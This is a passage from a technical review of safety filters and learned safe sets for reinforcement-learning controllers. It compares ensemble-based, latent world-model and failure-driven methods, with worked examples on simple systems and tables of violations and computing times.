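UPSi expands its terminal set with the union of all certified tubes instead of the hull of certified states. Every state in such a tube has a plan under the model, because the feedback rule steers it to the old terminal set. The union adds nothing between separate tubes, so it would not cover the pillar. It is an inner approximation of the safe set if the networks are accurate wherever they agree. To keep old tubes valid, Frauenknecht and colleagues also assume that, from one episode to the next, the noise estimate only gets more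 accurate and the region of agreement only grows. This assumption about how neural networks train has the same effect as the shrinking parameter set of Didier and colleagues, whose estimation method guarantees that the set shrinks.

The planner cannot easily search a union of thousands of ellipsoids, so UPSi replaces it with a convex approximation. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that this gives up some rigour to make exploration less restrictive. The approximation again includes states between the ellipsoids, so it may extend beyond the true safe set. Their learning experiments also used simpler tubes without feedback, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantees. The controller still broke fewer limits with UPSi than with the 2024 method on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone, while earning similar rewards. The improvement was larger on the cart-pole and the drone. They attribute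 this to model exploitation, which is a greater problem in systems with more variables.

### Learning the filter from scratch each time

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, which trains an additional neural network to act as the filter instead of using a hull or a list of certified states. For each state, the network outputs a direction w and a number b, and the filter accepts an action a only if w·a ≥ b. For example, if the action is a single number between −1 and 1, w = 1 and b = 0.5 would allow only actions of at least 0.5, such as steering hard to the right.

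The filter trains entirely inside the learned model. It earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the simulated system stays within its limits and in the region where the ensemble's predictions are certain enough, and a large penalty as soon as the system leaves either. A further term rewards it for leaving the controller as many actions as possible. The controller then collects real data under this filter, which improves the model and enlarges the region where its predictions are certain enough.

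After each such round, the program discards the filter and trains a new one with the new model. Eisele and colleagues do this to avoid getting stuck in poor solutions, but it also solves the problem of stale labels. If 0.52 is lost under the new model, its old safe label does not carry over to the next filter, so the estimate can shrink as well as grow. Retraining takes extra computing time, so they suggest reusing earlier filters in future work, though this could bring old errors back.

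The method can exclude safe states and include unsafe ones. It excludes safe states where the model is too uncertain, because it restricts the system to the region classed as certain. It can include unsafe states because Eisele and colleagues define safety as holding with high probability over a finite horizon. They do so because their noise is unbounded, so no controller could guarantee safety forever. A filter that checks about a hundred steps ahead may then accept a state from which failure is certain after 160. Its network may also misclassify particular states as safe or unsafe. The whole approach depends on the model being accurate in the region classed as certain.

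In the experiments, Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than the comparison methods. On the cart-pole, it had at most one failure in each of ten runs. It also worked on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, far more than a grid could handle. Its performance on the robot was strong from early on but then stagnated, and Eisele and colleagues consider it a limitation that the certain region grows slowly in high dimensions.

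### Safe sets in the memory of a world model

All these methods need a list of numbers that describes the state, but a robot with a camera has only images. A *world model* is a neural network that compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent*, and predicts how the latent changes with each action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the Hamilton-Jacobi approach to latents. A classifier learns which latents represent failures, such as a spilled drink, and a second network learns the safety margin from futures that the world model predicts. The world model can be trained beforehand, so the safe set need not grow during reinforcement learning, as it does in the methods above.

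The predicted futures can make this set too large. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model trained without data of a robot entering a failure region. When the robot approached the region, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. A filter that learns from such predictions can label a state safe even when failure is unavoidable, and this error expands the set where data are missing.

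A safety margin can offset part of this error. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) subtracts a small constant to allow for inaccuracy at the edge of the learned set. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adapts the margin while the robot runs. Its filter compares each predicted latent with the one it computes from the next image, and uses the recent errors to estimate how far off the model may be. It then takes the lowest safety value within that distance. This shrinks the estimated safe set after large errors, but the filter can't adjust for the first large error until it has happened.

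Even a perfect prediction cannot restore information that the latent leaves out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies what happens when a safe and an unsafe state have the same latent. A filter that uses only the latent must treat both states alike, so it either includes the unsafe state in its safe set or excludes the safe one.

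They measure this loss by sorting recorded transitions into cells with similar latents and actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 40 of 100 safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one, the overlap is 40 per cent, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse those 40 to refuse every recorded unsafe transition. A finer filter can refuse fewer safe transitions, but it cannot distinguish two states with exactly the same latent.

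Mootz and colleagues control the outward error statistically. The filter gives each proposed action a danger score and rejects it if the score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold using the scores of known unsafe actions that neither network saw in training. With 199 such actions and a permitted error of 5 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new unsafe action then has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, provided it comes from the same distribution as the 199. This holds for any latent and even for a poor classifier, though a poor classifier would reject more safe actions.

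The engineer can choose how many unsafe actions pass, but some still do, so the resulting set is not an inner approximation. The condition on the distribution is hard to meet during reinforcement learning because the actions the controller proposes change as it improves. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using the safety labels. A separate encoder that learned from these labels alone had the lowest overlap. At the same permitted error, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

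## What the 2024 experiments showed about violations, growth and computing time

Gronauer and colleagues tested their ensemble filter on four simulated machines. Controllers trained with the filter broke fewer limits than those trained with other methods, but usually still broke some. The filter was also far too slow for a real machine.

| Task | State variables | Limits | Source of the starting data |
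|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: swing up | 2 | Stay out of a sector just past the top; limited speed | Random inputs |
| Cart-pole: balance the pole at the centre | 4 | Pole within 12° of upright, cart within 2.4 m of the centre | A controller that balances the pole |
| Two-link arm: reach a target | 8 | Hand within 0.5 units of the base along each axis | A controller that keeps the hand within 0.15 units of the base |
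| Drone: take off and hover at 1 m | 12 | Limited tilt | A controller that takes off and hovers at 1 m |

Each task started with 8,000 steps of data, which is less than three minutes at 50 steps per second. The filter used five networks, and each experiment ran five times with different random seeds. An episode ended as soon as the state broke a limit, so the total number of violations during training is the number of failed episodes, and doesn't measure how badly the state broke a limit.

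### Violations during training

The five comparison methods encourage safety but do not enforce it. For example, Lag-TRPO adds a penalty for violations to the learner's objective, and the safety layer (SL) corrects each action using a learned linear model of how actions affect the limits. Such methods typically learn where the limits are by breaking them. Gronauer and colleagues deliberately included violations in the starting data for two of the methods, SL and SQRL.

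The filter led to significantly fewer violations overall, and only SL on the drone did comparably well. The final reward with the filter was slightly lower than that of Lag-TRPO, the comparison method with the highest reward. The difference was small on the cart-pole and the drone and larger on the pendulum and the arm.

None of the five methods plans ahead with a learned model and a terminal set, so the comparison cannot show how much the growing terminal set contributed. A comparison with a filter with a fixed terminal set would have been more informative.

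The safety argument rules out violations if its assumptions hold and the software follows it exactly, so each remaining violation means that an assumption failed or that the software departed from the argument.

### Adding a rough physics model

Gronauer and colleagues also tested a version in which each network only corrects the predictions of a physics model whose parameters are off by 20 per cent. This cut violations by roughly another factor of ten without lowering the reward. The pendulum had no violations and the drone had almost none.

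The system x⁺ = 2x + u shows why such a poor model helps. If the physics model has the coefficient 1.6, the network only has to learn the missing 0.4x, and a 10 per cent error in that term changes the prediction by 0.04x. If the network had to learn all of 2x, the same relative error would change the prediction by 0.2x.

The best results therefore depend on a model of the system, which the basic method was meant to work without. Many engineers have a model of this quality, but only the weaker results apply to a machine that nobody can model even roughly.

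### Steps without a plan

The filter failed to find a plan in 0 to 2 per cent of steps, depending on the settings and the seed, except on the arm, where it failed in up to about 39 per cent. The controller that collected the arm's starting data kept the hand in a circle covering only about 7 per cent of the allowed square, so the terminal set had to grow considerably. This may have contributed to the failures, but the experiments did not test it.

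A single failure does little harm, but when the number of consecutive failures reaches the number of steps in the plan, the software turns the limits into penalties and the safety argument no longer applies.

If the arm's failures had been independent, a failure rate of 39 per cent would produce four in a row about 2 per cent of the time. Gronauer and colleagues report that one failure can lead to a series of others, so such runs were probably more common than that.

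### How fast the terminal set should grow

On the pendulum, Gronauer and colleagues compared all 54 combinations of three ensemble sizes, three horizons, three delays, and training with or without the physics model. They ran each combination five times and measured the effect of each choice by averaging over all the others.

One experiment compared delays of 5, 10 and 20 epochs before a certified state could enter the terminal set. Longer delays led to fewer violations but less reward. Training lasted 200 epochs, so the cycle of certifying states and enlarging the set could repeat about 40 times with the shortest delay and 10 times with the longest. This comparison is the most direct evidence in the experiments that the speed of growth affects safety, but it used only the simplest of the four tasks and did not test a fixed terminal set.

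Larger ensembles also reduced violations, because any one network can block a plan by predicting danger. This makes the filter more cautious than necessary, since one mistaken network can block a safe plan.

Longer horizons sped up learning but caused more violations, because a longer plan lets the system move further from the terminal set. Suppose all networks have learned the coefficient 1.9 instead of 2 for x⁺ = 2x + u, and the terminal set is |x| ≤ 0.3. With a two-step horizon, the filter certifies states up to 0.485, which are all safe. With a five-step horizon, it certifies states up to 0.545, including unsafe ones above 0.5.

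For the main comparison, Gronauer and colleagues searched over settings for every method and reported only the results from each method's best setting, as is common in simulation. On a real machine, the violations during the search would count too, and for the pendulum alone, testing the 54 settings took 270 training runs.

### Why the cart-pole is difficult

A hanging pendulum returns to rest if the controller does nothing, so the controller can collect its first data there without much risk. The cart-pole starts with its pole balanced upright, where even a small error grows.

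For example, if a pole's mass is 1 m above the pivot and the pole is falling freely near the upright position, its lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds, so it takes that long to go from 6° to the limit of 12°. Gronauer and colleagues tried horizons of five and seven steps, which cover 0.10 and 0.14 seconds at 50 steps per second. A plan that short may end before the pole has fallen much further, so the filter has to rely on the terminal set to determine whether the controller can still keep the pole within the limit.

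Gronauer and colleagues observed that as the terminal set grows, it soon reaches states from which the controller cannot yet stabilise the pole. The networks need data from those states to learn how, and collecting the data may mean letting the pole fall. The researchers call this an unsolved problem. A longer delay does not provide data from beyond the states already reached.

### Computing time

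At 50 steps per second, a controller has 20 milliseconds for each decision. Gronauer and colleagues measured how long the filter took on the pendulum, using one core of a 2.2 GHz processor and five networks with 20 neurons in each hidden layer:

| Horizon in steps | Time the plan covers | Time to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 s | 0.12 s |
| 5 | 0.10 s | 0.68 s |
| 8 | 0.16 s | 4.96 s |
| 10 | 0.20 s | 7.89 s |
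| 12 | 0.24 s | 14.93 s |

Computing even the shortest plan took six times as long as the controller can wait, and computing the longest took about 750 times as long. In every row, the computation also took longer than the time the plan covers, so a real pendulum would have passed the end of the plan before the filter had finished computing it. This doesn't matter in a simulator, where the simulation pauses until the computation is done.

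The solver started from scratch each time. Starting from the previous plan would probably have been faster, since consecutive plans are similar. The timings are also rough, since the same setting, with five steps and five networks, took 0.61, 0.68 and 0.87 seconds in three separate series.

Using fewer or smaller networks saves time. One network needed 0.09 seconds at a horizon of five steps, but with a single network there are no other predictions to compare against. Five networks with 100 neurons per layer needed 26 seconds, so Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20 neurons per layer. Small networks may not represent complicated dynamics accurately, however much data is available.

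They state that computation grows with the cube of the horizon and with the cube of the combined number of states, inputs and constraints. The pendulum has three states and inputs in total, and the drone has sixteen. If each also had ten constraints, the drone would, by this formula, need eight times as much computation as the pendulum at the same horizon, or more than five seconds per decision at a horizon of five steps.

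### Two variables out of twelve

Limiting the constrained state variables to two keeps the hull quick to compute. The limit matters little for the pendulum, whose entire state is its angle and speed, but for the drone it leaves out ten variables. If the hull covers only roll and pitch, it doesn't distinguish a hovering drone from a level one rolling at 5 radians per second, which passes a tilt of 10° within 0.035 seconds, less than two control steps. The filter also checks the tilt at every step of the plan, but Gronauer and colleagues tried only four and five steps on the drone, so these checks cover at most a tenth of a second.

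The low number of violations on the drone is therefore weak evidence that the method can estimate a safe set in twelve dimensions. The task was also favourable, because the controller that collected the starting data already did exactly what the learner had to do. The networks had data from the whole route before training began, so the terminal set did not have to grow as much as on the arm.

### The missing comparison with the true safe set

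Gronauer and colleagues did not compare their estimated set with the true safe set on any of the four tasks, so the results do not show how many unsafe states the hull included or how many safe ones it left out.

The number of violations is a poor measure of whether the terminal set is safe. A violation may come from an unsafe state in the set, a bad prediction, or the penalties that replace the limits. A run without violations doesn't prove that the set was safe either, since the controller may never have visited the unsafe part. Similarly, a low reward doesn't prove that the set was too small, because wide tubes can also restrict the learner.

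The comparison for the pendulum would have required little computation, because existing grid solvers can compute an accurate safe set for a system with only two state variables. It would have given both errors as shares of the true set's area, as Korda reported them for the Julia map.

### A rerun in 2026

In a paper on the programme of the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Frauenknecht and colleagues reran the 2024 method as a comparison for their own filter, UPSi. They used eight seeds, left out the arm, and changed the other tasks somewhat. The cart had to move a metre to the side, the pole could lean up to 24°, and the drone started half a metre above the ground instead of on it.

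| Task | Steps without a plan, 2024 method | Steps without a plan, UPSi | Time per decision, 2024 method | Time per decision, UPSi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.56% | 0.04% | 0.25–0.96 s | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart-pole | 7.15% | 0.75% | 0.41–9.05 s | 0.27–1.68 s |
| Drone | 0.65% | 0.42% | 4.7–37.2 s | 10.0–25.8 s |

The 2024 method failed to find a plan much more often on the new cart-pole task than in its developers' tests, where the highest reported failure rate outside the arm task was 2 per cent. UPSi found plans more often on all three tasks and changed the learner's actions more often, which helps explain why it broke fewer limits. On each task, the 2024 filter changed no actions in at least one evaluation run, while UPSi changed at least 11 per cent of actions on the pendulum and 81 per cent on the drone. Many of these changes may have been tiny.

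The comparison somewhat favours UPSi. Frauenknecht and colleagues tuned UPSi for the altered tasks but kept the settings that had worked best for the 2024 method on the original tasks. Settings that worked for a pole limited to 12° and a cart that stays in place may not suit the new task.

UPSi's software also builds its terminal set from certified states, but more selectively. It drops states recorded shortly before an episode was cut short and states where the plan relied on noticeably relaxed constraints. It then removes outliers and forms a hull, or an ellipsoid for the drone. The first rule would remove a false certificate such as 0.52 in x⁺ = 2x + u if the episode was cut short soon afterwards, whereas the 2024 method never removes it. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that an engineer still has to check by hand how conservative the resulting set is.

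Growing the terminal set also weakens UPSi's fallback. When the filter has failed to find a safe action several times in a row and the old plan runs out, the software applies the learner's action uncorrected. It doesn't switch to the original backup controller, because that controller may not work everywhere in the larger set.

*Ensemble Probabilistic Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-Based Control* (Güzelkaya, Gronauer and Diepold, 2024) had already extended the 2024 method. Frauenknecht and colleagues call the extensions minor. They left the extended version out of their tests because it is similar to the original and its code is unpublished.

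Computing times improved most on the pendulum, where UPSi can make up to 25 decisions per second, half of what a 50 Hz controller needs. UPSi uses a different solver and planned without feedback in these tests, so the gain may not come from the new safety conditions. On the drone, it needed at least 10 seconds per decision, 500 times the 20 milliseconds available. At 10 seconds per step, planning the 102,400 steps of a training run one after another would take almost 12 days, for about 34 minutes of flight.

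## 2019 to 2026: shrinking an outer approximation with trajectories that fail

The sets in the 2024 experiments start small and grow as the filter certifies more states. An engineer can instead start with the constraint set, which contains every safe state, and remove states that failed trajectories show to be unsafe. This estimate shrinks with new data and remains an outer approximation as long as every removed state is unsafe.

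### Sorting starting states into staying and leaving

Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, study systems x⁺ = f(x) without inputs, such as machines with a fixed controller. Their method works without knowing f, but the engineer must be able to run the system from any chosen state. The constraint set must be compact, and the program draws starting states independently and uniformly from it.

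The program records when each run leaves the constraint set. Let T be the latest exit step among the runs that leave. The estimate is Ω_T, the set of states from which the system stays in the constraint set for T steps. Ω_T contains the safe set for any T, so its only error is the unsafe states it still includes.

Consider the last round after which the remaining unsafe states still make up a share ε or more of the constraint set. If at least one starting state is among them, its run leaves after that round, so T is later and the unsafe share of Ω_T is below ε. The probability that all N starting states miss these unsafe states is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.001, 2,995 starting states are enough for 95 per cent confidence, regardless of how many state variables the system has.

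The proof assumes that we can identify the runs that never leave, but we can't do that by observing them for a finite time. Wang and Jungers stop once the runs have lasted a long time and each state stays close to where it has been before. This test can accept many unsafe states. For example, under x⁺ = x + x² + 2 × 10⁻¹², no state is safe, but runs that start below 0 last for more than a million steps. A program that stops after 10,000 steps would count these runs as staying, so half of the constraint set would remain in the estimate.

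A simpler rule stops at the first round in which no run leaves the set. With enough starting states, this guarantees only that the set is *almost invariant*, meaning that few of its states leave it at the next step. No state is safe under x⁺ = x + x² + 0.0001 either, but about half of the constraint set remains after 100 rounds, and the next round removes less than 0.01 per cent of the constraint set.

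### Bounds from the nearest neighbours

Ω_T has no formula, so checking whether a state belongs to it means running the system for T steps. Wang and Jungers therefore sort a larger sample into staying and leaving points, using runs of only T steps. Let p be the distance from a state to the nearest staying point and q the distance to the nearest leaving point. The inner set contains the states with p − q ≤ −δ, and the outer set contains those with p − q ≤ δ. These sets correctly bound Ω_T if every staying state lies within δ of a staying point and every leaving state within δ of a leaving point.

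For example, the safe set of x⁺ = x + x² − 0.01 is [−1, 0.1]. Suppose T is large enough that Ω_T is practically the same set. If the highest staying point is 0.09, the lowest leaving point is 0.12, and δ is 0.02, then the inner set ends at 0.095 and the outer set at 0.115.

The program estimates δ from new random points, adds them to the sample, and repeats until δ is small enough. With 4,800 new points, the formula gives more than 99 per cent confidence that the condition on δ fails for at most 0.1 per cent of the constraint set. The inner set may therefore still contain a few unsafe states. This phase does depend on the number of state variables, since halving δ takes roughly 4 times as many points with two variables and 4,096 times as many with twelve. All four test systems had two state variables.

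### Removing failures and refitting the set

Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, start from a set that they assume contains the true invariant set. They draw 2,000 states from it, discard those that leave it in one step, and fit the smallest set of a chosen shape, such as an ellipsoid, around the rest. They repeat this on the fitted set until few states leave, then use a new sample to bound the fraction that leave.

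The smallest ellipsoid around a finite sample can exclude unsampled safe states, so the estimate may no longer be an outer approximation. In a test with a known ellipsoidal set, the result was 1.1 per cent too small. For a simulated two-legged walker, the final ellipsoid was ten times as large as the set from a method with a formal proof. However, 1.58 per cent of 13,000 sampled states left the ellipsoid after one footstep, while none left the smaller set.

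Uniform sampling seldom finds rare failures, so *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) samples more heavily where failures are likely and weights the samples to correct for this. In its tests, this took fewer samples than required by the bound that Dietrich and colleagues use. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (2021) shows that testing an unknown robot for safety amounts to finding an almost invariant set, and that deliberately testing dangerous cases need not bias the result.

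### Learning a half-space from a failure

When a system has inputs, a trajectory may fail because of the input rather than the state. Amine and colleagues therefore work with pairs (x, u) of a state and an input. They call a set of pairs *state-control invariant* if, for every pair in the set, the next state and some input also form a pair in the set. The largest such set within the limits pairs each safe state with all the inputs that keep it safe. A safety filter can use this set directly to check a proposed input.

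Their algorithm, Failure-Aware Iterative Learning (FAIL), finds this set for linear systems x⁺ = Ax + Bu with polytopic limits, without being given A or B. It starts with the polytope P of all state-input pairs (x, u) within the limits. Let X be the set of states that still have at least one input in P. A failure is a pair in P whose next state lies outside X and therefore violates at least one of the inequalities h·x ≤ g that describe X. The algorithm can identify which ones by checking the measured next state against these inequalities.

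The program then has to find all the pairs that would violate the same inequality. Because the system is linear, h·x⁺ = h·(Ax + Bu) is a weighted sum of the entries of x and u. Call the unknown weights a. Every recorded transition gives one equation,

a·(x, u) = h·x⁺,

whether or not it was a failure. If there are n_x state variables and n_u inputs, then n_x + n_u linearly independent transitions determine a. The program adds the half-space a·(x, u) ≤ g to the description of P, which removes every pair that violates it.

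Take the double integrator again, with limits of 15 on position, 10 on speed and 5 on the input, and suppose a run goes as follows:

| State (position, speed) | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | 4 | (5, 9) |
| (5, 9) | 0 | (14, 9) |
| (14, 9) | −4 | (23, 5) |

The last step violates x₁ ≤ 15. The three next positions give

5a₂ + 4a₃ = 5, 5a₁ + 9a₂ = 14, 14a₁ + 9a₂ − 4a₃ = 23,

with the solution a = (1, 1, 0). The new half-space is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 15, which is the correct condition because the next position is x₁ + x₂ whatever the input.

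The program then goes through the same run again. The state (14, 9) now lies outside X, so the step that led there counts as a failure too. Using the new inequality and the same three transitions, the regression returns (1, 2, 1), or x₁ + 2x₂ + u ≤ 15. Since u is at least −5, some input satisfies this only if x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 20. That excludes (5, 9), so the first step also counts as a failure and gives x₁ + 3x₂ + 2u ≤ 20. From (0, 5), only inputs up to 2.5 are therefore safe, so the input of 4 was already a mistake, two steps before the system broke its limit.

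### Why the cuts remove no safe pair

At the start, P contains every safe pair. Suppose it still does before some cut. A safe pair leads to a safe state, and that state and a safe input for it form another safe pair, which is in P. The next state is therefore in X and satisfies h·x⁺ ≤ g. The learned half-space contains exactly the pairs whose next state satisfies this inequality, so the cut keeps every safe pair. The cut also removes the failing pair, whose next state violates the inequality. P shrinks with every cut but always contains every safe pair, so X always contains the safe set.

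Lemma 4 of the paper states that the half-space is contained in the predecessor set, but its proof shows the reverse. The predecessor set is the intersection of all such half-spaces, so each of them contains it. If the half-space were contained in the predecessor set, as the lemma states, cutting with it could remove safe pairs.

Amine and colleagues also prove that P reaches the exact set after finitely many cuts if every round finds a new half-space. The proof assumes that finitely many half-spaces are enough, which is not true of x⁺ = 2x + u. For that system, the failing run from 0.51 gives six cuts, which lower the state's upper limit from 1 to 0.508, still above 0.5.

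### The test on the double integrator

Amine and colleagues tested the algorithm on the double integrator. The first two runs started at rest at the origin and applied the largest input in one direction or the other. Later runs started from random states in the current estimate and applied random inputs that the estimate allowed.

Six failing runs were enough to learn eight half-spaces in eight iterations. Four of these are x₂ + u ≤ 10 and the three in the example above, and the other four are their mirror images. Together with the six original limits, they make up all 14 half-spaces of the exact set, and the learned set matched it to within numerical tolerance. Learning them took 0.035 seconds, excluding the runs.

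To decide when to stop, the program tested up to 1,200 random runs in each iteration. After the eighth iteration, no runs left the estimate. On a machine with unknown dynamics, this would be the only check. By the same calculation as for the 2,995 starting states, 1,200 runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.25 per cent of such runs fail, but they do not prove that the set is exact.

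### What the failures cost

The method assumes that the system is allowed to fail and that someone can then reset it. The program can end a run as soon as the state leaves X, even if the system hasn't yet broken a real limit, because X contains every safe state and failure is unavoidable from any state outside it. At (14, 9), for instance, the position is still within its limit, but the next position will be 23 whatever the controller does.

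A noise-free linear system also probably doesn't need failures. Three gentle steps near the origin, such as (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1) and (2, 1), would be enough to find A and B without any failures, because each transition records both variables of the next state. The predecessor recursion would then compute the exact set of pairs, which took 0.26 seconds in the test by Amine and colleagues. They argue that each half-space has only three unknown coefficients, whereas A and B have six, and that an engineer who learned A and B would still have to run the recursion. But the three transitions used to find one half-space would also determine all six entries of A and B, and the eight half-spaces have 24 coefficients between them.

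### How noise can remove safe states

With noise, the regression no longer returns the exact half-space. Suppose a gust in the example moves the second next position from 14 to 15, so the last step leads from (15, 9) to (24, 5). The solution becomes roughly a = (0.78, 1.23, −0.29), and the cut is

0.78x₁ + 1.23x₂ − 0.29u ≤ 15.

The state (10, 5) is safe, but only with full braking, u = −5, which brings the system to rest at the limit of 15. For this state and input, the left side is 15.4, so the cut removes the pair. No safe input remains for the state, so the estimate excludes it even if every other cut is exact.

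Later data cannot bring the state back, because P only shrinks. The method of Gronauer and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it never removes a false certificate. A wrong cut can also be too weak and leave unsafe pairs in P, so the result may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation. Fitting more transitions by least squares would reduce the error but not remove it.

If the engineer knows a bound on the noise, one remedy is to remove a pair only if it violates the inequality under every model that fits the data. The estimate then remains an outer approximation but shrinks more slowly. Gaussian noise has no such bound, and Amine and colleagues leave the Gaussian case to future work. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets* (2026) computes robust invariant sets from noisy data by solving matrix inequalities. It explains that earlier methods do not extend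 easily to disturbances, measurement noise and estimation errors together, because the three interact.

### Learning from failures in nonlinear systems

When the dynamics are nonlinear, the boundary between safe and failing pairs is generally curved, so a flat cut can remove safe pairs. In *control-affine* systems, the next state is linear in the input for any fixed state. Eisele and colleagues use this property in their filter, whose half-space of allowed actions changes with the state.

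In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) learn from failures without assuming any form for the dynamics. They measure a state's safety by the size of the set of inputs that keep the system in the safe set. For x⁺ = 2x + u with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, every input is safe at x = 0, so the measure is 1. At x = 0.4, only inputs from −0.5 to −0.3 are safe, so it is 0.2. At x = 0.5, only the input −0.5 is safe, so it is zero.

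The program gives each state-input pair the measure of its next state, or zero if the pair leads directly to failure. It starts with optimistic values. If every input at a state leads directly to failure, that state's measure drops to zero once the program has tried them all. The same then happens to states where every input leads to one of these states, and so on backwards. Heim and colleagues prove that, for systems with finitely many states and inputs, the values of all unsafe pairs reach zero if random sampling continues forever.

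In practice, the program fits a Gaussian process to the measure, which loses this guarantee but needs far fewer samples. It calculates the measure from an optimistic set and chooses inputs from a smaller, cautious set. It can sometimes locate the edge without crossing it, because the measure falls smoothly on the way there. In the example, the measure falls from 0.6 at 0.2 to 0.4 at 0.3, and a straight line through those values reaches zero at 0.5. Where the measure dropped abruptly, the program needed many more failures.

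In each test, about 8 per cent of samples were failures, or roughly 20 of 250 for a simulated hovering spaceship and 40 of 500 for a simple model of a runner. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for systems whose failures are "costly but not critical", such as small legged robots. They also report that old samples keep outdated estimates of the measure, which can interfere with newer ones.

Researchers have also used failures as negative examples in imitation learning, where a robot learns from demonstrations, and in reinforcement learning, for example to shape rewards or steer exploration. According to Amine and colleagues, this work does not produce explicit constraint sets that provably prevent an observed failure from happening again.

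### When an outer set is good enough

A safety filter can keep a system safe even if the set of inputs it allows includes some unsafe ones. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) consider a filter that picks the allowed input closest to the one a given controller proposes. Suppose the controller proposes −0.2 at the state 0.4 in x⁺ = 2x + u. The closest safe input is −0.3. The allowed set must exclude the unsafe inputs between −0.3 and −0.1, which are at least as close to the proposal as −0.3 is. It can include the unsafe inputs above −0.1, because the filter will never choose them while −0.3 is allowed.

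Massiani and colleagues use the term *critical set* for the unsafe pairs that the set has to exclude. They prove that if a closed set of pairs excludes the critical set and contains the inputs the filter would choose with the exact set, then a filter using it chooses those same inputs at every safe state. The program can therefore learn by following the controller and correcting the set where the system fails, without exploring the rest.

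They tested this on a version of the hovering spaceship, starting from a cautious set. After 196 samples and four failures, the filter's inputs differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2 per cent of the input range, even though the learned set was 43 per cent smaller than the exact one. When the controller proposed random inputs, every unsafe pair at a safe state was critical, so the program had to learn the whole boundary.

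This advantage is smaller in reinforcement learning because the controller's proposals change during training. If the controller in the example later proposes 0.3 at the state 0.4, the filter will accept it because the set still includes that input. The next state is 1.1, which breaks the limit.
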